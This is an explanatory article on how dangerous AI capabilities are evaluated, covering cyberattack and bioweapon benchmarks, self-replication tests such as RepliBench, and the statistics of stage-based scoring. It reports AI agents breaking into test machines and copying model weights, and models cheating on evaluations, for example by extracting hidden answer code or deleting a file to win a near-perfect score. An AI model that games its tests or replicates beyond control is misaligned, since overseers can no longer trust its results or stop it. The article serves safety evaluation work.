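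An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. It solved both of the trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues grouped the results by skill:

- Operational security, which means avoiding detection and attribution: 40%
- Malware development: 30%
- Information gathering and reconnaissance: 11%
- Vulnerability exploitation: 6%

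They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Many of its failures were mundane, such as typing a command with the wrong options or trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working. They suggested that it may have done better at avoiding detection because those challenges depend less on long sequences of exact commands.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that evaluators have concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did best. They say its evasion skills matter mainly in later phases such as Installation and Command and Control. By their estimates, however, those two phases make up less than a tenth of the cost of an average attack, so cheaper evasion there would save attackers little.

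A solve rate is also only indirect evidence of how much work a model saves. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an expert weeks, or no time at all if checking its output takes as long as writing the program. The framework recommends more direct measures, such as the time a model takes compared with a human, but the main published results are solve rates. These results are also out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since.

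### Biological weapons: from categories to questions

Designers of biological tests have few real attacks to study. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) note that, as far as they know, no developer of these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They therefore built their list, which covers only bacterial weapons, from the existing literature and the judgment of ten experts in biology and security.

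The list has nine categories, which contain 27 elements, which in turn contain 117 tasks. Each task has queries, the questions someone might ask while trying to complete it. The lowest level is the prompt, the exact text that an evaluator gives to the model. In a similar list for opening a bakery, "premises" would be a category, finding a site would be an element, and comparing rents would be a task. One query might be how much a shop on a particular street costs per month.

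| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon Determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target Selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent Determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and Execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack Enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational Security | 3 | 13 | 95 |

OpenAI has used a coarser division. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its biological tests cover five stages: Ideation, Acquisition, Magnification, Formulation and Release. Ackerman and colleagues give separate categories to activities that require little or no biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding the authorities. They argue that other benchmarks neglect these activities, although the activities affect the technical choices and AI models can help with them.

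**Deciding which tasks matter.** The experts included only tasks specific to biological weapons, and only those they expected to remain requirements for at least five years. They then rated each task in four ways:

- Is it essential, or does it only make success more likely?
- Does it apply to every biological agent, objective and pathway, or only to some?
- Is it technical, operational or both?
- How much could an AI model help, from not at all to extensively?

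An evaluator needs to consider the first two ratings together, because an attacker can avoid a task that is essential on only one pathway by taking a different pathway.

Ackerman and colleagues used the rating for AI's potential help to decide how many people would write queries for each task. Most tasks had at least three writers, but tasks where the experts thought AI could help extensively had five. Seven of the writers were experts. The other eight had little or no technical background in biology, and their questions were meant to resemble those of less skilled attackers.

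This approach makes sense with a limited budget, but it gives the least coverage to tasks where experts expect little from AI. If a model were useful for those tasks, the benchmark would be less likely to reveal it. Ackerman and colleagues themselves call the rating "hardly a definitive judgment".

The writers produced 2,991 queries. Researchers removed those that people could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside ones that would apply to any kind of terrorism, which left 1,361.

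These cuts make the set better for measuring uplift, because a model adds little by answering questions that a search engine already answers. But an attacker would still need the easy and general information that was cut, so the remaining queries don't cover everything an attack requires. An evaluator therefore can't use them alone to judge whether a model could carry out an attack without a capable human.

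The framework is a plan for testing, and Ackerman and colleagues report no model scores. They left writing the prompts and selecting the most informative ones to later papers. They share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users, because an attacker could use it as a blueprint.

### Autonomous replication: testing the components

A model that could copy itself to new computers without human help would be hard to stop, because someone would have to find and disable every copy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025 to track the abilities this would require. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four capabilities:

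- **Obtaining resources:** getting money and computing power.
- **Obtaining weights:** getting hold of the numbers learned in training, without which a copy can't run.
- **Replicating onto new computers:** setting up a working copy there.
- **Persisting:** keeping access to those computers over time.

The tasks are simplified versions of real activities, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

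Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest model in the first results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one scores just above 50%. The result therefore shows that the model could sometimes do many of the parts, but not that it could do them reliably.

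The latest available figures are from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier result for Claude, which counted groups of tasks above a certain score.

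The report also shows how the five best models performed on each capability in the third quarter of 2025. They were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to replicate onto new computers and persist there. The institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. In the real world, a model would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. RepliBench scores its tasks separately and, as Air and colleagues point out, never combines them in one continuous test.

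The low scores on later stages may not apply to newer models either. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that AI agents had broken into deliberately vulnerable test machines and set up working copies of a model there. The agents had to find the weakness in each machine, but the machines had no defenses, so the experiment does not show that agents could do the same to well-protected systems.

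### Several routes to the same harm

A model may not need all four of RepliBench's capabilities, even though they look like a chain. If it takes over someone else's computer, for instance, it doesn't have to earn money to rent one. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to represent such alternatives.

Irregular gives the model a level for each capability by testing it on tasks of increasing difficulty and finding the point at which its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Separately, evaluators use the threat model to work out which combinations of capabilities would make the harm possible. Each combination specifies a minimum level for each capability in it. The model poses the risk if it reaches every minimum level in at least one combination.

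In Schneier's attack trees, each set would be an AND node, and an OR node would join the sets. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. An agent that can only write deceptive messages to employees can't do this. If it also has basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving through a network, the risk is much greater.

The method is only as good as the list of sets. In the invented example below, a model tries to copy a company's confidential files. The numbers give the level each route requires and the level the model has reached.

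```
ROUTES THE EVALUATOR LISTED

1. Find an unknown software flaw    needs 4, has 2   NO
   AND move through the network     needs 2, has 3   YES
                                    Route 1: blocked
OR
2. Deceive an employee              needs 3, has 1   NO
   AND move through the network     needs 2, has 3   YES
                                    Route 2: blocked

Evaluator's conclusion: the model CANNOT do it.

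A ROUTE NOBODY LISTED

3. Use a leaked password            needs 1, has 2   YES
   AND move through the network     needs 2, has 3   YES
                                    Route 3: open

Correct conclusion: the model CAN do it.
```

Every measurement in this example is correct. The mistake is in the list of routes, so more runs or better elicitation on those routes would not reveal it.

An evaluator who leaves out a route may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability. The omission can't lead them to wrongly conclude that the model has it, because an open route stays open however many others exist. Leaving out a requirement has the opposite effect. If route 3 also required the model to get past a second login check, an evaluator who forgot that check could wrongly conclude that the route was open. Adding an unnecessary requirement can also make the evaluator wrongly conclude that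 the model lacks the capability. This is a good reason to mark tasks as essential or merely helpful, as Ackerman and colleagues do.

The right sets also depend on who is involved. Irregular says organizations should adapt threat models to their own concerns, but it doesn't explain how to find all the sets.

OpenAI's tests of its o1 models show why the choice of requirements matters. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), OpenAI tested "necessary substeps" of dangerous autonomy instead of the whole task. No version of o1 it tested passed either of the two main tasks related to self-replication. The same paper describes AI systems that copied themselves without human help.

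These results do not necessarily conflict, since the models and test conditions differed. Air and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations of self-replication gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. That access let the agent skip steps that would otherwise be necessary.

### Routes that nobody listed

Ackerman and colleagues warn that attackers may find pathways that benchmark designers have not imagined, partly because attackers may be more motivated to look. Rodriguez and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from thousands of real cases, but those cases cover only what people had already tried and investigators had noticed, and attackers with a more capable model may try something else.

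AI agents can also find their own routes. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, including logging in to the target machine and then gaining full control of it. On one target, 94% of runs reached full control but only 79% reached the login milestone, because agents could gain control without logging in. An evaluator who treated the login as a required stage would have counted some successful runs as blocked.

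In the same experiment, agents usually copied the model's weights from the machine where they started. Some downloaded the weights from a public website instead, although nobody had suggested it. An agent that failed a test of direct transfer might therefore still have obtained the weights. Evaluators can find such routes by reading the records of whole runs, but only after an agent has taken them.

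### Stages that are too large or too small

A stage that covers too much can hide a dangerous ability in a low average. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of the questions in a large biology benchmark. Its answers to the other 25% might together give fairly complete instructions for one important task, even though the overall score looks reassuring.

A second example compares two models on 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One model answers four questions in every group. The other answers every question in five groups and none in the rest. Their totals of 40 and 50 look similar, but the second model may be able to take a person all the way through several parts of the process. Scores for each group would show the difference.

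Very small stages cause different problems. If 20 questions all depend on one underlying skill, a small improvement in that skill can raise 20 scores at once and look like broad progress. A detailed list of stages also reveals more to a potential attacker. And when evaluators reduce a stage to isolated questions, they do some of the model's work by deciding which questions need answering.

The size of the stages can even change which ones count as bottlenecks. Under the 10% rule that Rodriguez and colleagues use, a stage that takes 18% of an attack's cost is a bottleneck. If an analyst splits it into two stages of 9% each, neither counts as one, although the attack has not changed.

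Bottlenecks also move when AI reduces the cost of a phase. Suppose the average shares in their survey described a single attack, and AI reduced the cost of Weaponization to zero. Reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the total cost to about 30% of what remained. Exploitation and Delivery would rise from just under 10% each to about 15% and 13%. An evaluator who kept testing only the original bottlenecks would miss the new ones, so evaluators need to repeat the analysis as models improve.

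### Practical know-how

Written tests are a poor measure of how much a model helps with stages that people carry out by hand. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Yet in earlier studies, a range of models did not help people significantly more than the internet alone. Someone working in a laboratory has no list of possible answers to choose from and may not even know what has gone wrong.

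Evaluators can test skills closer to practical work without running a laboratory. The AI Security Institute asks models open-ended questions about failed experiments. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged about 44% in biology. The institute also tests whether models can give advice based on photographs, such as those of laboratory equipment. Models first did better than experts on these questions in mid-2025.

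Good advice helps only if the user can follow it. A novice may photograph the wrong thing, leave out an important detail or lack the skill to carry out a correct instruction. The institute says that novices in its internal studies could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests the advice has practical value, but persistent people might both ask more questions and do better work. Unlike written tests, a controlled laboratory trial can separate these explanations.

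### Work between stages

When evaluators divide a task into stages, they miss some work that belongs to no single stage. The AI Security Institute found an example when it tested whether models could design plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases without being told which ones to look for, but they struggled to produce a complete design and sometimes failed to put the sequences in the right order. Scores for finding the sequences alone would have overstated the models' ability to design plasmids.

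Staying undetected is also hard to assign to one stage, because the traces an agent leaves when it breaks in may matter only later, when it tries to keep its access. If evaluators start that later stage from a clean prepared state, the test won't include those traces.

Engineers who use integration readiness levels give each connection between components its own score. The AI frameworks assess these connections less systematically. DeepMind's simulated networks require a model to combine skills, but Ackerman and colleagues attach each query to a single task, and RepliBench doesn't score the move from one capability to the next.

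In tests of one openly available model by Air and colleagues, the largest drop in success came at the handoff between two agents. The first agent broke into the target machine and then started a second agent to copy the model there. Of the 47 runs in which the model did not refuse the task, the first agent gained full control of the target in 64%, the second agent found the model files it had to copy in only 26%, and 19% ended with a working copy.

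That handoff was needed only because the researchers split the task between two agents, so that neither would run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. When a model had enough context, they used a single agent for the whole task. A developer could therefore remove this obstacle by giving the model more context, even if the model became no better at breaking into machines or copying files.

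## Scoring a single stage

To score a model on a task that represents one stage, evaluators can count complete successes, give credit for partial progress, measure how much help the model needs, or find the hardest version of the task it can complete. The choice of method can determine whether a model looks capable or harmless.

### Success rate from a prepared state

The simplest score is a success rate, the fraction of runs from a prepared state that reach the milestone.

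With few runs, this fraction is only a rough estimate. It is therefore useful to report an upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose a model fails a stage in all ten tries. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. Setting that chance to 2.5% gives the bound:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

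This is a one-sided 97.5% upper bound. Ten failures are good evidence that the model succeeds less than 31% of the time, which is a long way from showing that it can't do the stage. More runs lower the bound, but slowly:

| Tries, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

A single success is more conclusive, because it proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

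The bound applies only to the task and setup the evaluator used. Gekker and colleagues warn that seemingly minor factors, such as the style of the code or irrelevant information, can change a model's success rate considerably. An evaluator may therefore learn less about a stage from a hundred runs of one task than from ten runs of each of ten tasks.

### Partial credit from checkpoints

Evaluators can record progress within a stage by adding checkpoints and giving credit for each one. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) does this for research replication, which means testing a published claim on new data. It uses 39 social and behavioral science studies that human researchers had already tried to replicate, with those researchers' plans and reports as the answer key.

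The benchmark has three stages and 3,128 checkpoints. The agent first extracts information from the paper and searches the web for new data. It then plans and runs an analysis. Finally, it interprets the results and decides whether they meet the criteria for a successful replication.

| Stage | Part | Checkpoints | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Information from the paper | 936 | 63 | 61 | 64 |
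| Extraction | New data (all required sources found) | 86 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Generation | Plan | 1,170 | 69 | 84 | 79 |
| Generation | Analysis | 390 | 69 | 95 | 95 |
| Interpretation | Reading of the results | 507 | 87 | 95 | 91 |
| Interpretation | Final verdict (correct) | 39 | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Another language model, GPT-4o, graded most of the checkpoints, and the figures without a percent sign are its average grades on a scale of 0 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues treat these grades as approximations. The human level is also below 100. On extracting information from the paper, human annotators scored only 71 when GPT-4o compared their answers with those of other annotators.

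The scores show where agents struggle, which a single pass or fail would not. But an agent can earn high partial credit and still get the wrong result. GPT-5-mini scored 87 for interpretation, yet only 49% of its verdicts were correct. Always giving the same verdict would have done about as well, since 20 of the claims met the criteria and 19 did not. o3 scored higher than GPT-5 for interpretation but gave fewer correct verdicts. A high interpretation score can accompany a wrong verdict when an agent describes its results accurately but draws the wrong conclusion, or correctly interprets an analysis that contains a mistake.

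Checkpoints can also penalize a model for working in an unexpected order. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on planning partly because it left some of the work until the analysis. Nguyen and colleagues looked at its runs and concluded that it had divided the task differently rather than failed.

Reporting the parts separately also matters. The data search, where agents did worst, accounts for less than 3% of the 3,128 checkpoints, so a pooled score would barely reflect that weakness. Even within the search, the score depends heavily on the rule for success. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of the 19 studies that included a search, but found all the required sources for only 3.

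### Starting states and elicitation

Nguyen and colleagues started the later stages of ReplicatorBench from a prepared state. For the analysis, they gave the agents the correct new data so that mistakes in the search would not carry over. GPT-5's analysis score of 95 therefore measures how well it works with data that it usually failed to find in full. In a real replication, it might have to use incomplete data or notice that it had the wrong file.

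A prepared state can also make a step harder. In one comparison, GPT-5 received the data with or without the human researchers' code. It wrote better plans without the code, because it typically spent more time exploring the data, but its interpretations and final verdicts were worse.

These effects depend partly on how evaluators build the starting state. Højmark and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, a person writes a correct solution to the earlier stages. This solution is usually tidy, but the model may have to work out what someone else did and why. In the second, the evaluator saves the model's own successful runs of the previous stage and picks one at random for the model to continue.

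The second method keeps the model's notes, its minor errors and the resources it has already used. Højmark and colleagues allowed 30 messages for a whole task, so a run that took 25 to finish the first stage had only five left. But the method needs at least one run that completed the previous stage. If only one did, every run of the next stage starts from the same state, which may be unusually good or bad.

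Weak elicitation lowers a stage score because the evaluator sees only what the model does with the prompts, tools and time it gets. A model fails the stage if it runs out of messages one step before the milestone, even when a few more would have let it finish. Repeating the same inadequate setup would make the low score more precise but no closer to the model's best performance.

Some ReplicatorBench results suggest how large the effect of elicitation can be. GPT-5 with ordinary web search tools found at least one required source for 12 of 19 studies, while a version of GPT-5 tuned for search did so for only 3. The two versions differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation. Still, an evaluator might reasonably have chosen the search-tuned version for a search task and seriously underestimated what GPT-5 could do.

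Agents also completed more analyses when they had to translate the researchers' code into Python first. Much of the code was in other languages, such as R, and agents often could not get it to run because of missing software. But some translations changed the numbers, so the verdicts did not reliably improve. Elicitation that raises the score for one stage can give the next stage worse inputs.

### Hints and guided subtasks

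When a model fails a stage completely, an evaluator can give it some help and see how far it gets. Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues later used in their risk models, was an early example. In its unguided mode, according to Gekker and colleagues, the model must solve the whole puzzle to score. Cybench also divides each puzzle into subtasks and calculates the average success rate across them. Gekker and colleagues recommend this score when the concern is a model helping a person.

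The guidance may contain part of the solution. Suppose the puzzle is to find the password to a locked file, and the first subtask is to find which old letter in the same folder mentions a pet. This subtask gives away that the letters matter and that the password may be a pet's name. Success on it shows that the model can find a name in a letter, but working out to look there may have been the hardest part. The average doesn't measure how much of the puzzle the subtasks gave away.

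### Counting an expert's help in bits

Phuong and colleagues, who proposed the milestone method, also suggested a way to measure human help. In their expert best-of-N method, the model proposes several next actions at each step, and software sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps.

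The expert gives more help when they have to go further down the list. Phuong and colleagues measured this help in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)).

| Position of the chosen action | Weight | Help in bits |
|---|---|---|
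| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

Multiplying the weights gives an estimate of the model's chance of succeeding alone. If the expert picks the first action, then the second, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%.

The weights act as probabilities, fixed in advance, that the right action will be at each position. They add up to 1 over an infinite list, and the first position always gets half, however good the proposals are. If 15 of 16 proposals would make progress, a model acting alone would choose well about 94% of the time, but the method would still assign a weight of at most 50%.

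Højmark and colleagues explain the mistake using importance sampling, a statistical technique for studying rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. The correct weight for an action is the chance that the model takes it alone, divided by the chance that the model takes it with the expert's guidance. When nearly every proposal is good, the expert changes little, so this ratio is close to 1.

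To check the method's calibration, meaning how well its estimates match actual success rates, they used ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times without help, then three times with an expert choosing among 16 proposals at each step. All ten estimates were too low. Five of them show the pattern:

| Task | Success without help | Expert best-of-N estimate |
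|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 0.4% |
| Write and reuse a number-sequence program | 76% | 13.8% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.8% |

The doubling task has eight steps, and eight first choices in a row give an estimate of (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, even if the model rarely makes a mistake. The estimates also failed to rank the tasks correctly, since the program-modification task, which the model got right only 3% of the time, had a higher estimate than the doubling task. Højmark and colleagues had left out failed expert-guided runs, an omission that could only have raised the averages.

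The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old models by now, but the error comes from the formula and would also affect newer models. No simple conversion table can correct it. If an evaluator adds a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task, the task becomes barely harder but takes at least one more bit. With enough such steps, it will take as many bits as a task that the model almost never completes.

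The method can still be useful for exploration. An expert can guide a model into behavior too rare to appear in ordinary runs, and when the expert picks a proposal far down the list, that shows where the model needed help. But someone has to read many proposals at every step, and the method's estimates are nearly always too low, which makes them a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

### Difficulty curves

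An evaluator can test a model on versions of a stage that vary in difficulty, rather than measure its success rate on just one version. Irregular's capability levels come from such tests. As difficulty increases, the success rate usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate crosses a fixed threshold, such as 10%.

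Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. These two invented models have the same level at 10%:

| Difficulty | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |

If the evaluator reads the curves at 50% instead, X's level is between 3 and 4 and Y's is between 1 and 2. The right rate depends on whether an attacker can fail and still try again.

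A few results can also move the crossing point. The Gemini model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested solved 14% of medium challenges and 8% of hard ones, so its curve crosses 10% between those levels. One more success on a hard challenge would have raised its hard score from 8% to 17%, and the curve would not have crossed 10%.

The difficulty scale can be wrong too. Cybench rates puzzles by how quickly the fastest human team solved them, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some puzzles take long only because a computer has to try many combinations. A team may see the solution at once and then wait for the program to finish.

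METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also measures a task's difficulty by estimating how long it takes a human expert. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

ErnestScribbler (2026) found in an informal reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that this result depends heavily on the human times. METR had used the average time of successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated rate of progress from model to model was much more stable.

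A model's score also depends on the tasks and the testing software. When METR (2026) changed both in January but kept the models the same, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

### Deciding what counts as success

Every method so far requires someone to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which is difficult when a model finds a shortcut. In one case that Gekker and colleagues cite, an AI system had to produce output identical to a file's contents. It deleted the file, produced nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

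METR (2026) encountered a more serious version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

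METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The rule also changes Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, at 11.3 hours Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

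None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

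For a dangerous capability, the threat model can help determine whether an unintended shortcut should count as success. If the stage is breaking into a computer, finding an unintended way in may be exactly the skill that matters. But if the shortcut works only because the evaluator left the answer on the test machine, it is little evidence that the AI could break into a real target.

Cheating also makes it harder to compare models. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take improper shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If rates differ that much in a capability test, the rule for handling cheating will affect some models' scores far more than others'. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats,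 so two evaluators who word their instructions differently could apply the same rule to the same model and get different results.

Some stages have no automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer METR results. The tests included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Human judges are harder to fool with a trick like deleting a file, but they cost more and may disagree about what is useful.

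## Calculating whole-task success from stage scores

In the milestone method, evaluators multiply the success rates for each stage to estimate the chance of success on the whole task. The estimate is accurate only under conditions that real tasks often don't meet. It also covers only one attempt, while an attacker or an AI agent may make many.

### Multiplying the stages

In the invented task with stages A to D, the model's success rates were 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. Out of 1,000 complete runs, about 900 would pass A, 720 would also pass B, 360 would get through C, and 36 would finish D. The model would therefore complete the task 3.6% of the time:

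P(whole task) = P(A) × P(B after A) × P(C after A and B) × P(D after A, B and C) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.036

Every factor after the first is the conditional probability that a run passes a stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The equation is exact if a run can complete the task only by passing all four stages in this order. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how well the prepared states match the ones real runs would reach.

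Simple multiplication also gives a whole-task success rate of zero if a model fails all ten runs of one stage, although ten failures don't prove that the model can never complete the stage. Phuong and colleagues avoid this by assuming before the test that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the mean estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so ten failures give 1/12, or about 8%.

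### Why stage tests need fewer runs

Most runs of the whole task end early and provide no data on the later stages. In the example, only about 36 of 100 such runs would reach D, and three or four would finish. An evaluator who instead starts 100 runs from a prepared state at D gets 100 tests of that stage.

Højmark and colleagues show that N runs of each stage almost always give a less variable estimate than N complete runs. If p is the whole-task rate and p₁, p₂ and so on are the stage rates, the variance of the milestone estimate is approximately:

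(p²/N) × [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + …]

With 100 runs per stage, the example's milestone estimate of 3.6% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With 100 complete runs, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and an evaluator would need about 260 complete runs to match the milestone estimate. A complete run of this task includes about three stage attempts on average, so 260 runs take about 770 attempts, compared with 400 for the milestone method. Stage D causes almost nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the milestone estimate, so any extra runs should go to that stage.

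The reduction in runs is much larger when the difficulty is spread over several stages. Suppose each of the four stages has a 10% success rate, which makes the whole-task rate 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who makes 400 complete runs has only a 4% chance of seeing a success. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, they would see about ten successes at each. The resulting estimate of the whole-task rate could easily be wrong by half, but matching its precision would take more than 20,000 complete runs.

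Engineers use a similar technique, called subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare failures. They sample many different intermediate states, whereas an evaluator may start every run of a stage from the same human-written solution.

### Checking the estimates against complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on the same ten tasks they used for expert best-of-N. They chose tasks whose subtasks depended on each other in sequence, which should favor the method. Each task had two to eight milestones. For every task, they made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone, with the runs for each later milestone continuing from the model's own successful runs of the previous one.

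They graded the complete runs under two rules. Under the strict one, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Strict success rate | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |
| Analyze a file of food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
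| Write and reuse a number-sequence program | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% |
| Calculate and reuse a Fibonacci number | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
| Calculate a runner's time to the Moon | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% |
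| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |

The estimates matched the strict success rates well. The strict rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval only for the program-modification task, where it was 1%, or one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the interval's upper limit, 100 runs would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

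When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven measured rates were above the upper limit. Two of the seven, for the number-sequence program and the runner's time, were so close to the limit that another hundred runs might have put them within it. Some of the other errors were large. On the freon task, the estimate was 56%, but the agent got the right final answer in 91% of runs.

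The missing successes came from runs that did not follow the prescribed path. On the freon task, 58 of the 100 runs passed every milestone, and another 33 reached the right answer without doing so. The milestone method counts only the first 58. An agent can do the steps in a different order or skip one entirely, as some hacking agents did when they took full control of a machine without logging in. Højmark and colleagues expect the gap to grow with more complex tasks. A programmer with several bugs to fix could start with any of them, so a list of milestones that sets one order leaves out most of the valid solutions.

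Underestimating whole-task success is the more dangerous error in a safety test. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at finding their own ways to complete the task, which would make the underestimate larger.

The closest later test is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Postman, a company that makes software for connecting programs. It gave 19 models office-style jobs in simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, and tested each subtask alone and in chains of up to 20. Excluding chains that no model passed, models passed 74% of the 20-subtask chains, 33 percentage points more than the product of the subtask pass rates. Including those chains lowers the pass rate to 61% and probably narrows the gap.

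The chains were easier than 20 subtasks in a row. Wan and colleagues linked only some of the subtasks, and they graded a chain on its final result and on the earlier results that later steps needed. The successful runs took a median of 14 calls to the simulated services, fewer than one per subtask, so agents were probably skipping work that the goal didn't require. Multiplying the subtask success rates also counts 20 chances to submit the final answer incorrectly, while a chain has only one. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did the job correctly and made a mistake only in the submission.

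### Repeated attempts

A 3.6% success rate may sound low, but it is little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 complete tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.036)^50 ≈ 0.84

Here every failure sends the model back to stage A, so it needs about 83 stage attempts on average to complete the task. If it instead kept its progress and repeated only the stage it failed, it would need an average of about 14 attempts, the sum of 1/0.9 at A, 1/0.8 at B, 1/0.5 at C and 1/0.1 at D.

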